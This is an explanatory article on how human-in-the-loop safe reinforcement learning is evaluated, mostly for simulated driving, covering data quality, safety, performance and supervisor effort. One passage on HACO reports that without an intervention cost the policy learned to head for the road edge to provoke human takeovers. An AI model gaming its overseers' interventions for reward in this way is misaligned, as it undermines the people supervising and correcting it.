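# How human-in-the-loop safe reinforcement learning is evaluated: data quality, safety, performance and user trust

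## What happens when a person supervises a learning system, and what can be measured?

Human-in-the-loop safe reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error while a person watches and takes control when something is about to go wrong. Engineers use it for tasks such as driving, where a mistake can injure someone and nobody can write down in advance everything the machine should do. The person's interventions protect the machine and whatever is near it during training, and the machine also learns from them. Four criteria matter in judging such a system: the quality of the data the person supplies, safety during and after training, performance at the task, and the trust of the people who use the finished product. Most of the published experiments and nearly all of the research on trust involve automated driving.

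### A car that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning divides time into short steps. At each step the learning system, or agent, receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. Its surroundings then change, and it receives a reward, a number that grades what just happened. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) note in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the approach suits problems with an obvious goal but no obvious way to reach it.

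*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving simulator of the same name, which illustrates these terms. The state consists of 240 distance readings, like those of a laser scanner with a range of 50 metres, plus the car's speed, heading and steering, its distance from the road edges, and the position of the next checkpoints on the route. The actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The reward at each step is the car's forward progress along the lane plus one tenth of its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. At the end of the drive, the car gets 10 points for arriving or loses 5 for crashing or leaving the road.

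A car that moves forward one metre in a step at 40 km/h therefore receives a reward of 1.05, 0.05 of it for speed. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, which is one drive ending in arrival, failure or a time limit. With this reward, the return mostly measures how far the car got.

Training begins with a policy that acts almost at random. The policy improves by trying actions and shifting towards those that led to higher returns. When it is driving a car, some of those trials end in a collision.

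### Keeping safety apart from reward

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time one happens, which researchers call reward shaping. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the policy turns out reckless, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. OpenAI, in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat (2019), compared the penalty to a collision fine for a driver who is paid by the trip. The driver can afford the fines if the trips pay well enough.

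The alternative is to count unsafe events in a separate ledger, the cost, and to put a ceiling on it. The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the loop of state, action and reward above, with the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as:

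maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over policies π, subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c is the cost, and E is the average over many drives under the policy π. The discount factor γ, typically 0.99, makes later events count for less. The designer picks the limit d, for instance one collision per drive. *SGPC*, a safe-learning method from 2026, still starts from this formulation.

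Many algorithms solve this problem by giving each collision a penalty λ and training the policy on r − λc. After each round, they raise λ if the average of c was above the limit d and lower it if the average was below. The designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a high final λ means the policy had to give up a lot of reward to stay within the limit.

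The ceiling applies to an average, so individual episodes can exceed it. Suppose d is 1 and a policy drives nine episodes without a collision, then has five collisions in the tenth. Its average (ignoring the discount) is 0.5, which satisfies the constraint. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about temperature limits in chemical plants, where the formulation gives a statistical guarantee but does not rule out individual violations. A stricter version requires every step to stay within the limit. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, this is hard for algorithms to learn, and engineers often enforce it with something outside the learning system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

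A second gap is that an algorithm must observe some collisions before it can use them to adjust its penalty for colliding. When OpenAI (2019) released Safety Gym, a set of test tasks for safe learning, it described the goal as algorithms that are safe even while they learn, like a car that learns to avoid accidents without having them. A human supervisor who can intervene is one way to get closer to that goal.

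### The takeover rule

At each step the policy proposes an action and the person decides whether to let it stand. Let I be 1 when the person takes over and 0 otherwise. Then:

executed action = I · a_human + (1 − I) · a_policy

Under this rule, either the person or the policy drives at each step, and the car never blends their commands. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, applied it to a real car with simulated obstacles. Their expert took control by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button, while a separate safety driver monitored the vehicle. They wanted the expert to have long, uninterrupted stretches of control because people who share the controls with a program notice a lag and begin to overcorrect.

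The switch determines what data the training produces. Suppose that in some state the policy proposes a swerve 30% of the time and the supervisor vetoes every swerve. The person then produces 30% of the executed actions in that state, and the policy produces the other 70%, none of which are swerves. The recorded drives come from this mixture, and they contain few of the situations that follow an uncorrected mistake. Once the supervisor is gone, the policy can drive into those situations with little experience of them.

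Methods differ in how much of the mixed human and policy data they keep. Kelly and colleagues train only on the steps that the person controlled. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that a policy retrained only on interventions can change so much that it makes different mistakes. Their method gives the interventions extra weight but also keeps the policy's steps, so that the new policy stays close to the old one.

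Besides taking over, people can give demonstrations by driving the car themselves. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes demonstrations, which do not depend on what the policy did, from corrections, which improve on a particular flawed attempt. Demonstrations are safe to collect because the policy is not driving. But a policy that simply copies them, a technique called behavioural cloning, learns only from situations that a competent driver gets into, and its small errors soon lead it into situations it has not learned from. In DAgger, an older remedy, the expert labels the right action for the states that the policy itself reached. This requires many labels in continuous control. Mandlekar and colleagues calculate that a 30-second robot task at 20 steps per second would require 600 labels for every attempt.

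Preference judgements require less of the person. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had a human overseer compare two short segments of behaviour and choose the better one, and they trained the agent to behave as the overseer would prefer. However, the recorded behaviour has already happened, so only a takeover can change the outcome of a drive in progress.

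The types of feedback overlap, however. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) constructs preferences directly from corrections, and some earlier methods also learn from the moments when the person could have intervened but did not.

### The process, the policy and the people

There are three things to evaluate after a supervised training run. The first is the training process: how many steps it took, how many of them the person drove, and how many collisions happened. The second is how the finished policy drives alone in places where it did not train. The third is the people, both those who supervised and those who will later ride.

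Ray and colleagues recommend three measurements for safe learning: the final policy's performance, its compliance with the cost limit, and the average cost over all of training. These cover the training process and the final policy but not people, because the benchmark involves none. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a later study with a human supervisor, also reports results for training and the final policy separately, and adds the amount of human data to the training results.

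Safety needs separate measurements for the training process and the final policy, because a supervisor can prevent almost all collisions during training and still produce a policy that crashes when it drives alone. Task performance is a property of the policy alone, since good driving during training may be due to the supervisor. Data quality is a property of the training process, although it depends on the supervisor's skill, attention and reaction time.

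Trust mostly concerns different people from those who supervise the learning. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of such a system into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Experts guide the agent while it learns and decide whether it is ready, and end users meet it only after deployment. A supervisor who has watched a self-driving car fail for an hour and a passenger who has never seen it fail have little reason to trust it equally. How much trust is appropriate also depends on what the policy can do, so a trust score means little without the policy's results.

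### HACO: one supervisor, fifty minutes, a hundred scenes

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), which presents a method called HACO, reports nearly all of the process and policy measurements in a single table. Newer papers, such as *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), report improvements over earlier human-in-the-loop methods. The HACO experiment is still a good one to learn from because it compares learning with and without human supervision on the same roads.

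HACO uses no reward from the simulator. It trains the policy to maximise the average of

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

The first term, Q, estimates how well an action fits what the person wants. Whenever the person takes over, the algorithm raises Q for the action they chose and lowers it for the action the policy had proposed in the same state, in effect treating the takeover as a preference judgement.

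H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its actions are. Maximising it keeps the car exploring within the range the supervisor tolerates.

The last term, Q_int, is the expected future cost of interventions, and the policy learns to keep it low. Q describes the value of driving with an expert ready to take over, so without Q_int the policy can gain by heading for the edge of the road, which makes the expert take over. When Li, Peng and Zhou removed Q_int, the policy learned to do this and reached its destination in none of the test drives.

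The penalty for an intervention is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the person's action, each treated as a vector of control signals. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions, and it applies only at the first step of a takeover. With a flat penalty of 1, the car learned to stay at its starting point. The researchers attribute this to reaction time. A person often takes over a moment late, when the policy may already be correcting itself, and a flat penalty then punishes a good action. The cosine compares direction and ignores size, so if the policy brakes gently where the person brakes hard, and neither steers, the penalty is zero, although the Q term still reflects the difference.

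The researchers also derive an upper bound on the risk during training. It depends on how often the supervisor's own actions are unsafe (ε), how often the supervisor lets an unsafe action through (κ), and how wide a range of actions the supervisor tolerates (K′). That is useful as a list of what training safety rests on, and two of the three items are human error rates. As a number it needs care. The printed bound is

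[ ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

but the steps of the proof lead to ε in the last term, without the square. With γ = 0.99, K′ = 1 and both error rates at one in a thousand, the printed version gives 0.21 and the unsquared version about 10.

The main experiment ran in MetaDrive, which assembles road maps automatically from blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and junctions, so researchers can test a policy on new roads. HACO trained on 50 scenes and was tested on 50 others. The obstacles were traffic cones, warning triangles and other vehicles, some of them moving. Each collision added 1 to the cost. In MetaDrive's safety tasks, a collision does not end the episode, so one episode can contain several. MetaDrive's generated scenes have no pedestrians or cyclists.

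One person supervised each run with their hands on a steering wheel and took over by pressing a paddle beside it. A run lasted about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps. The person drove for 8,316 of those steps on average, a takeover rate of about 28%. Nobody supervised the test drives.

Li, Peng and Zhou compared HACO with a range of other methods, among them these five:

- SAC with reward shaping: soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience from earlier in training, with a fixed penalty for each collision.
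- SAC-Lagrangian: the same algorithm with the adjustable price λ and a cost limit of 1.
- PPO with reward shaping: proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from what the current policy has just done and so needs more driving, again with a fixed penalty.
- HG-DAgger: the method of Kelly and colleagues, which imitates the person's actions on the steps that the person controlled.
- IWR: intervention weighted regression, the method of Mandlekar and colleagues, which imitates both the person's and the policy's steps but draws equally from each, so that the rarer rescues weigh more.

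| Method | Training steps | Training violations (total) | Test return | Test violations per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 1,000,000 | 2,760 ± 950 | 386.8 ± 35.1 | 0.73 ± 1.18 | 0.82 ± 0.18 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 ± 490 | 352.0 ± 101.9 | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 0.73 ± 0.29 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 1,000,000 | 24,340 ± 3,560 | 335.4 ± 12.4 | 3.41 ± 1.11 | 0.69 ± 0.08 |
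| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38.4 | 111.9 | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77.4 | 299.8 | 3.39 | 0.64 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30.1 ± 11.4 | 349.3 ± 11.5 | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across five runs for the SAC and PPO rows and three for HACO. HG-DAgger and IWR ran once each, so the variation between runs is unknown for them. Their 50,000 steps include 30,000 that a person drove beforehand, because both methods must start from a policy with basic driving skills.

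HACO's advantage over SAC with reward shaping is entirely in training. The two finished policies reach their destinations about equally often and collide about equally often, but HACO had 30 collisions in training and SAC had about 2,760. (These are totals over runs of very different lengths, so they are not rates.) SAC-Lagrangian's finished policy averages 0.72 violations, below its cost limit of 1, but it had 1,840 collisions in training. All six policies fall well short of the human expert, who reached the destination in 98% of episodes and averaged 0.16 violations per episode.

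Training on demonstrations alone worked much worse. Li, Peng and Zhou also recorded an hour of expert driving, about 36,000 steps, and trained a policy on it by behavioural cloning. The policy reached its destination in 1% of the test episodes, although the expert had driven more than four times as many steps as HACO's supervisors did.

Test returns can be compared within this table, but only to a limited extent with results elsewhere. The arrival bonus here was 20 points, whereas the MetaDrive paper gives 10. That paper also tested SAC with reward shaping in the same simulator, after half as many training steps. It reported a similar success rate (0.80) but 3.38 violations per episode, compared with 0.73 here.

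The researchers also ran a smaller trial in CARLA, an urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). CARLA looks more realistic than MetaDrive and includes pedestrians, traffic lights and changing weather. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a standard research platform that is also widely used in industry and competitions. HACO trained for 8,000 steps and PPO for 500,000 in Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road. In the test town, Town 2, which has 1.4 km, both reached the destination in 35% of episodes, but HACO had 11.84 violations per episode and PPO had 80.84.

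## How good are the data that supervisors supply?

A person drove 8,316 steps in an average HACO run, but this count does not show whether the person steered well, took over in time, would have acted the same way on another day, or ever encountered the situations in which the car was most likely to crash. Researchers can measure each of these separately.

| Part of data quality | A way to measure it | What the measurement requires |
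|---|---|---|
| Corrective action | Steps needed to finish the task after the person's action, divided by steps needed after the best action | A well-trained reference policy to estimate both numbers |
| Timing of the takeover | The error that built up before the person stepped in, or the person's own rating of the delay | A log of errors, or one question after each takeover |
| Consistency | The spread of takeover times and actions when the same scene comes up again, for one person and between people | Repeated scenes |
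| Coverage of rare dangers | The number of separate takeovers in each type of dangerous situation | A list of situation types |

A single overall score would be of little use to anyone running the training, because it would not distinguish a clumsy supervisor, who needs practice, from a distracted one, who needs a rest.

### How good is the corrective action?

Grading an action requires knowing what a better one would have achieved. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) built a way to do this for robot manipulation in *Q-OIL*. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The participants controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of those steps.

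For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and two value functions. V*(s) estimates how well things will go if the reference policy acts from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) estimates the same thing when some other action a comes first. The robot earns its reward only when it finishes, and the discount factor γ shrinks that reward with every step that passes, so a value is really a measure of time. If the robot will finish n steps from now, the value is proportional to γⁿ, and a logarithm recovers n. This gives a score for any action:

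suboptimality(s, a) = n(s, a) / n(s, a*) = 1 + log_γ[Q*(s, a) / Q*(s, a*)] / log_γ Q*(s, a*)

Here a* is the reference policy's action. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot would finish 20 steps after a* but 60 steps after the person's action, so the two values are 0.818 and 0.547. The base-γ logarithm of their ratio is 40, the number of extra steps, and the score is 1 + 40/20 = 3.

The participants' corrections averaged a score of 3.16, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations and, by definition, 1.00 for the reference policy. One likely reason corrections scored higher than demonstrations is that a demonstration starts from a convenient position, while a correction starts wherever the robot has got into trouble.

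The researchers also calculated how much progress the robot made towards finishing during each takeover. In 83.0% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1% the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person stepped in. The human action still had a higher value than the robot's own in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so more than half of the corrections helped.

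These scores depend on a learned value function, which is most reliable in situations that the reference policy often visited, so someone who pursues a good but different solution may get an undeservedly low score. Another of the study's findings suggests that this could have happened. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the corrections with what the final policy of each run would have done in the same states. The final policy's actions had higher values, although people and policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Supervisors cannot see which solution the policy is heading for, and the researchers explain the gap in values by saying that people often favoured a different one, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

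A method that copies people can learn a bad action even if every action in its data set is good. For example, drivers may be able to pass a stopped van safely on either side, but a policy that averages a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right will drive into it.

The figure of 3.16 should not be applied to driving. The participants moved the arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller, whereas most people who supervise a car have used a steering wheel for years. The score also counts only time to the goal, so a driver who braked for a pedestrian would score lower. A reference value function for driving has to penalize collisions as well.

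### When do people take over?

Many learning methods assume that a person takes over because the machine's latest action was bad. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by comparing the value of the robot's action with the value of the best action, V*. The ratio was nearly the same at steps where people intervened as at steps where they did not, but the change in V* over the preceding steps differed. People tended to take over after V* had stopped rising or begun to fall, and the researchers built this pattern into a simulated supervisor.

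People took over when the robot was making no progress, so the time of the takeover is a poor guide to which action was the mistake. However, the study describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If they were also told to do this, the instruction may have encouraged the pattern. Driving may also differ, because a car can make good progress until it crashes.

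Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model the timing as a tolerance for accumulated error. Each step has a cost c*(s, a), which measures how bad the supervisor considers the action. The supervisor adds up the costs over a window of the last w steps and takes over when

c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α

The threshold α is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted or overly trusting one. Suppose a car is drifting out of its lane, each step of drift adds 0.1 to the window's total, and w is 30. A supervisor with α = 0.5 takes over at the sixth step, and one with α = 2 at the twenty-first. If each step adds only 0.05, the total never exceeds 1.55, and the supervisor with α = 2 never takes over. A single serious error can exceed the threshold immediately.

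Intervening late harms the data because it changes what the data demonstrate. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a robot veers off its path and the expert intervenes just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, which imitates the supervisor's actions, on three data sets of equal size but different average delays.

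| Delay | Reward | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3,714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
| High | 3,343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

High delay reduced the reward by about a fifth and tripled the terminations, although the amount of expert data was the same. This is good evidence that delay alone can spoil the data, but it is not evidence about people, because a program acted as the supervisor. The humanoid is too difficult for a person to control.

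People did supervise the same team's driving tests, which used a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. Sometimes they failed to react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers also asked them to tolerate more error as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust, so some of the delay was deliberate. After each takeover, the supervisor rated the delay from 1 to 4:

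1. The car had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps.
3. It was about to fail without immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

The team's learning method uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. For example, a stretch that led to a takeover at threshold 3 had a cost above 3, so it was worse than a stretch that did not lead to a takeover at threshold 2, whose cost was at most 2. The method learns a cost for individual actions from many such comparisons.

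On a simulated motorway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Part of the gain came from extra unsupervised drives, without which the failure rate was 50%. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with the thresholds they had asked for, the failure rate was 58%, so the ratings contained useful information. The benefit was much smaller at a junction, where the policy failed in 40% of drives and HG-DAgger in 45%.

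The length and frequency of takeovers also matter. Li, Peng and Zhou found that a policy trained with HACO reached its destination in 83% of test episodes when supervisors made frequent short takeovers, and in 40% when they made rare long ones. The 40% comes from a single run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that HACO penalises the policy only at the first step of each takeover, so a few long takeovers provide few penalties to learn from.

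Other methods require supervisors to intervene differently. Kelly and colleagues, for example, wanted long stretches of human control for HG-DAgger. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that stepping in at every minor mistake slowed training and made the policy too reliant on help. Under their protocol for training real robot arms, the operator completes the task by hand for the first three to five episodes. After that, when the arm goes badly off course, the operator lets it continue until time runs out, and steps in early only if the same error happens twice in the same place. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

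This is acceptable for a robot arm inside a safety boundary but not for a car on a public road. The timing that helps the agent learn most may therefore differ from the timing that prevents the most harm, so evaluators should report which instructions the supervisors followed.

### Would the same person do the same thing again?

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. Each operator's timing varied between viewings by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second, for over half of the interventions. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

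Marking a video differs from supervising a machine because a late mark has no consequences. By the fifth viewing, an operator also knows that the robot will fail and roughly when, so some of the variation in the answers could be learning rather than noise. Two operators are too few to show how much people in general differ.

Inconsistent timing matters because some methods penalise the action just before a takeover. If the supervisor takes over a second later the next time, the penalty falls on a different action, possibly a harmless one. Most methods average these outcomes into a single value. GAINS instead estimates the range of returns that might follow an action and prefers actions whose worse outcomes are still acceptable.

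Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulation. People decided when to intervene, and a trained program supplied the corrective actions, which kept the quality of those actions constant. On a box-pushing task, GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials, 44 percentage points more than RLIF, an earlier method that learns from the same signals but uses single values instead of a range of returns. The two methods differ in other ways too, but GAINS's success rate also fell clearly when the researchers replaced only the range of returns with a single value.

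Consistency of action needs a separate measurement. Zhao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the actions in 20 human demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The spread was small while people picked up the knot and large where the task required precision. Their method, SiLRI, uses this spread to decide how closely the policy must follow people in each state:

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ(s)

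Here π(s) is the policy's action, β(s) is the average human action, σ(s) is the spread of the human actions, and κ is a constant. The policy must stay close to the human actions in states where people agree, but has more freedom to find something better through trial and error where they vary. SiLRI enforces this limit with a separate multiplier for each state, which works like the collision penalty λ in constrained reinforcement learning.

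After 60 minutes of training on the knot task, SiLRI succeeded every time. HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% because the operators added more poor interventions.

The spread of the actions measures how consistent they are, not how good they are. A supervisor who always brakes too late produces a small spread. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the spread is large even though everyone drove well.

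### Weighting human actions by the learner's own estimates

Another way to deal with uneven data is to give each human action a weight that depends on how good it seems. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, do this in a method called Hug-DRL. Their policy learns partly by seeking actions with a high estimated value Q and partly by imitating the person. The strength of the imitation in a given state is

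ω = λᵏ · { max[ exp( Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_policy) ), 1 ] − 1 }

Here λ is slightly below 1 and k is the training episode number, so human guidance counts for less as training goes on. (This λ is unrelated to the collision penalty.) The rest of the formula compares the value of the person's action with the value of the policy's action. As printed, it also takes the largest result across the stored data, which would give every human action the same weight. The researchers describe a weight that distinguishes good guidance from bad, so the example applies the formula to each action separately.

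Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van early in training, when λᵏ is still about 1. The policy would continue straight ahead, and the learner's estimated value for that action is 2.0.

- One supervisor steers left into an empty lane, which the learner values at 2.7. The difference is 0.7, exp(0.7) is 2.01, and the weight is 1.01. The policy moves towards this action.
- Another supervisor steers right, towards the kerb, which the learner values at 1.5. The difference is −0.5 and exp(−0.5) is 0.61. The formula raises this to 1 and then subtracts 1, so the weight is 0 and the policy does not imitate the action.

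The learner supplies all of these values and can get them wrong. If it wrongly values driving straight ahead at 3.0, the difference for the left turn becomes −0.3, and the policy ignores the action that would have saved the car. If it wrongly values the turn towards the kerb at 4.0, the exponential magnifies the error and gives that turn a weight of 6.39, more than six times the good turn's weight.

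These errors are also most likely early in training, when λᵏ is largest and they do the most damage. Zhao and colleagues warn that value estimates are unreliable at that stage. Wu and colleagues themselves note, in discussing a pre-trained policy, that the value network may not recognise a good human action at first. A takeover cannot directly correct an inflated value for the action the policy proposed, because the car never carries that action out. The damage is limited somewhat because a weight of zero removes only the imitation. The human action stays in memory, and the learner can still update its estimates from what happened next.

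*Q-OIL* does not need to grade each correction. It adds a small, fixed bonus to the value of every human action, and the bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer. If the bonus carried over into the value of earlier states, the policy would learn to provoke takeovers, as HACO's did without its intervention cost. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore keep two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and use only the one without it to value later states.

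### What did the test of Hug-DRL show?

Wu and colleagues divided 40 participants among several experiments in a driving simulator. A participant took over by turning the steering wheel more than 5 degrees, and the program took control back once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. A participant who deliberately held the wheel steady could therefore lose control to the program, so the data depended on the equipment as well as the person.

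In the main comparison, ten participants each trained a policy with Hug-DRL, with a version that gave human actions a fixed weight, and with a version that let people take over but did not make the policy imitate them. The average reward during training was −0.488 for Hug-DRL, −0.550 with the fixed weight, −0.586 without imitation, and −0.597 for ordinary reinforcement learning without human guidance.

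The researchers then tested the trained policies in five new traffic scenarios. Hug-DRL completed all its drives, and the policy trained without human guidance completed 84.6%. The other two human-guided policies did worse, completing 76.9% without imitation and 65.3% with the fixed weight. Wu and colleagues suggest that poor human actions had disrupted the training. The percentages fit only 26 drives per policy, so the exact ranking could easily change, but the result is a reason not to assume that human guidance is always better than none.

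### Does a less skilled supervisor produce a worse policy?

Another ten participants supervised Hug-DRL without the 30 minutes of practice that the main group had. The average training reward was −0.48 with these supervisors and −0.21 with the practised ones. Wu and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11) and conclude that the method does not require especially skilled supervisors.

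That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because failing to detect a difference between two small groups does not show that they are equal. The reported p-value is also hard to reconcile with the averages, which lie about 1.7 standard deviations apart (the standard deviations were 0.17 and 0.14). A comparison of ten people with ten others would normally detect a gap that large. The researchers also found no significant difference between people with and without a driving licence, but only five participants had no licence.

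Zhao and colleagues measured skill by the number of steps per successful episode, which requires no reference policy. To push a T-shaped block into place, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one 125. Each operator then supervised one training run per method. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% late in training. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 40%. These results are consistent with imitation depending more on the supervisor's skill, but with only one run per operator, the difference could be due to chance.

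In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) tried to limit the damage a poor supervisor can do. Their method, PE-RLHF, adds a conventional traffic model, which is a set of formulas for keeping a safe distance and changing lanes. When a person takes over, the program estimates the value of the person's action and the model's action, and carries out the one with the higher estimate. If a tired supervisor steers off the road, the program can use the model's action instead.

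The test ran in MetaDrive with a supervisor who had at least 20 hours of experience in the simulator and an amateur who had less than one hour. The amateur stood in for a supervisor whose performance had deteriorated.

| Method | Training violations, experienced supervisor | Training violations, amateur supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| HACO | 36.59 | 165.54 |
| PE-RLHF | 16.61 | 35.19 |

With the amateur supervising, HACO's violations rose by a factor of 4.5 and PE-RLHF's by a factor of 2.1. PE-RLHF's traffic model seems to have prevented much of the harm, but the researchers ran each sensitivity test, including this one, only once. An inexperienced driver is also an imperfect substitute for a tired expert, who may know what to do but react too late.

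Huang and colleagues argue that their method guarantees performance at least as good as the traffic model's. The proof covers the combination of person and model during takeovers, not the policy when it drives alone. The choice between the two actions still relies on estimated values, as Hug-DRL's weights do, although Huang and colleagues average several value networks to reduce the error. The guaranteed minimum is also low, since the traffic model on its own reached its destination in 31% of test episodes because it often got stuck behind stationary obstacles.

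### Do the data include the rare dangers?

A skilled, prompt and consistent supervisor can still supply no examples of the situations that matter most. If a certain kind of dangerous encounter occurs once in 200 drives on average, there is a 61% chance that a training run of 100 drives will not include one. An evaluator cannot detect this gap from the total number of human steps, because the supervisor may have spent most of them on ordinary bends.

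A theoretical measure of coverage compares the states that the car visits during supervised training with the states that the policy would visit alone. Huang and colleagues state a limit on the gap between them:

‖d_mix − d_policy‖₁ ≤ [ βγ / (1 − γ) ] · E‖π_human − π_policy‖₁

Here d_mix and d_policy describe how often each state occurs with and without the supervisor. β is the intervention rate, weighted towards states where the supervisor and the policy disagree strongly. The last term is their average disagreement. The limit implies that the gap shrinks as the policy needs less help.

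The numerical value of the limit is rarely informative. With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 99 times β, so if β is 0.1 and the average disagreement is 0.5, the limit is 4.95. The gap can never exceed 2, so this limit rules out nothing. Even a small gap could matter, because it could consist entirely of the rare states in which the car crashes.

It is more useful for the evaluator to list the types of danger and count the separate takeovers in each. For MetaDrive, the list could start with the situations in which Huang and colleagues say the traffic model fails: broken-down vehicles, traffic cones, roadblocks and cars that suddenly cut in. Ten takeovers at ten different roadblocks should count for more than one long takeover at a single roadblock, even if the number of human steps is the same. If a category has no takeovers, the evaluator can add scenes of that type before training ends.

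When supervisors intervene promptly, some categories are hard to fill because the car rarely gets into the situations that follow an uncorrected mistake. Zhu and colleagues considered whether late takeovers might make a policy more robust by covering these situations, but found that they made the data less effective overall. In a simulator, the evaluator can cover them without late takeovers by starting some episodes in dangerous positions and asking the supervisor to recover.

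Deliberate disturbances show whether the coverage was sufficient. Zhao and colleagues trained a robot to close the lid of a bin, then moved the bin just as the gripper approached. HG-DAgger's success rate fell from 93% to 7% over 15 trials, while SiLRI's fell only from 100% to 93%. But when the researchers moved the decorative knot, SiLRI's success rate fell from 100% to 53%, mainly because the gripper, the part of SiLRI that learned by simple imitation, failed to close once it was above the knot.

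## How much human work does training take, and what does a falling takeover rate show?

HACO's supervisors drove for 8,316 steps in an average run, or just under 14 minutes at the simulator's pace of about ten steps per second. The run lasted about 50 minutes. For the other 36, the supervisor sat with both hands on the wheel and watched for a reason to take over, but the count of human-controlled steps excludes that time.

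### Measures of effort

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled steps | Count the steps at which the person drives | Watching |
| Takeover rate | Divide the human-controlled steps by all steps | Watching, and the length of the run |
| Separate takeovers | Count the times control passes from the policy to the person | How long each takeover lasted |
| Supervision time | Measure the time for which the person must be ready to take over | How demanding that time was |
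| Self-reported workload | Give the person a questionnaire | Lapses that the person did not notice |

One supervisor may drive 1,000 steps in a single stretch, while another makes 50 takeovers of 20 steps each. Their takeover rates are the same, but the second supervisor has to notice 50 problems and react to each.

The rate also depends on who is supervising. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different amounts of experience corrected a robot arm that was learning to hang up a mug. They controlled 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the steps in the first round, and 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7% over all three rounds combined. If the rounds were equally long, the second operator controlled only about 12.5% of the steps in the last two rounds, so a cumulative rate can hide much of a recent fall.

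In *Easy-IIL*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish actively operating a robot from passively monitoring it. In their method, a conventional program learns a task from one human demonstration and then supplies most of the other demonstrations and corrections. They report that this reduced the operating burden by a factor of 9 to 10, and participants in their user study reported a lower workload. But a person still watches the robot and steps in when it is about to fail, so this reduction does not apply to monitoring.

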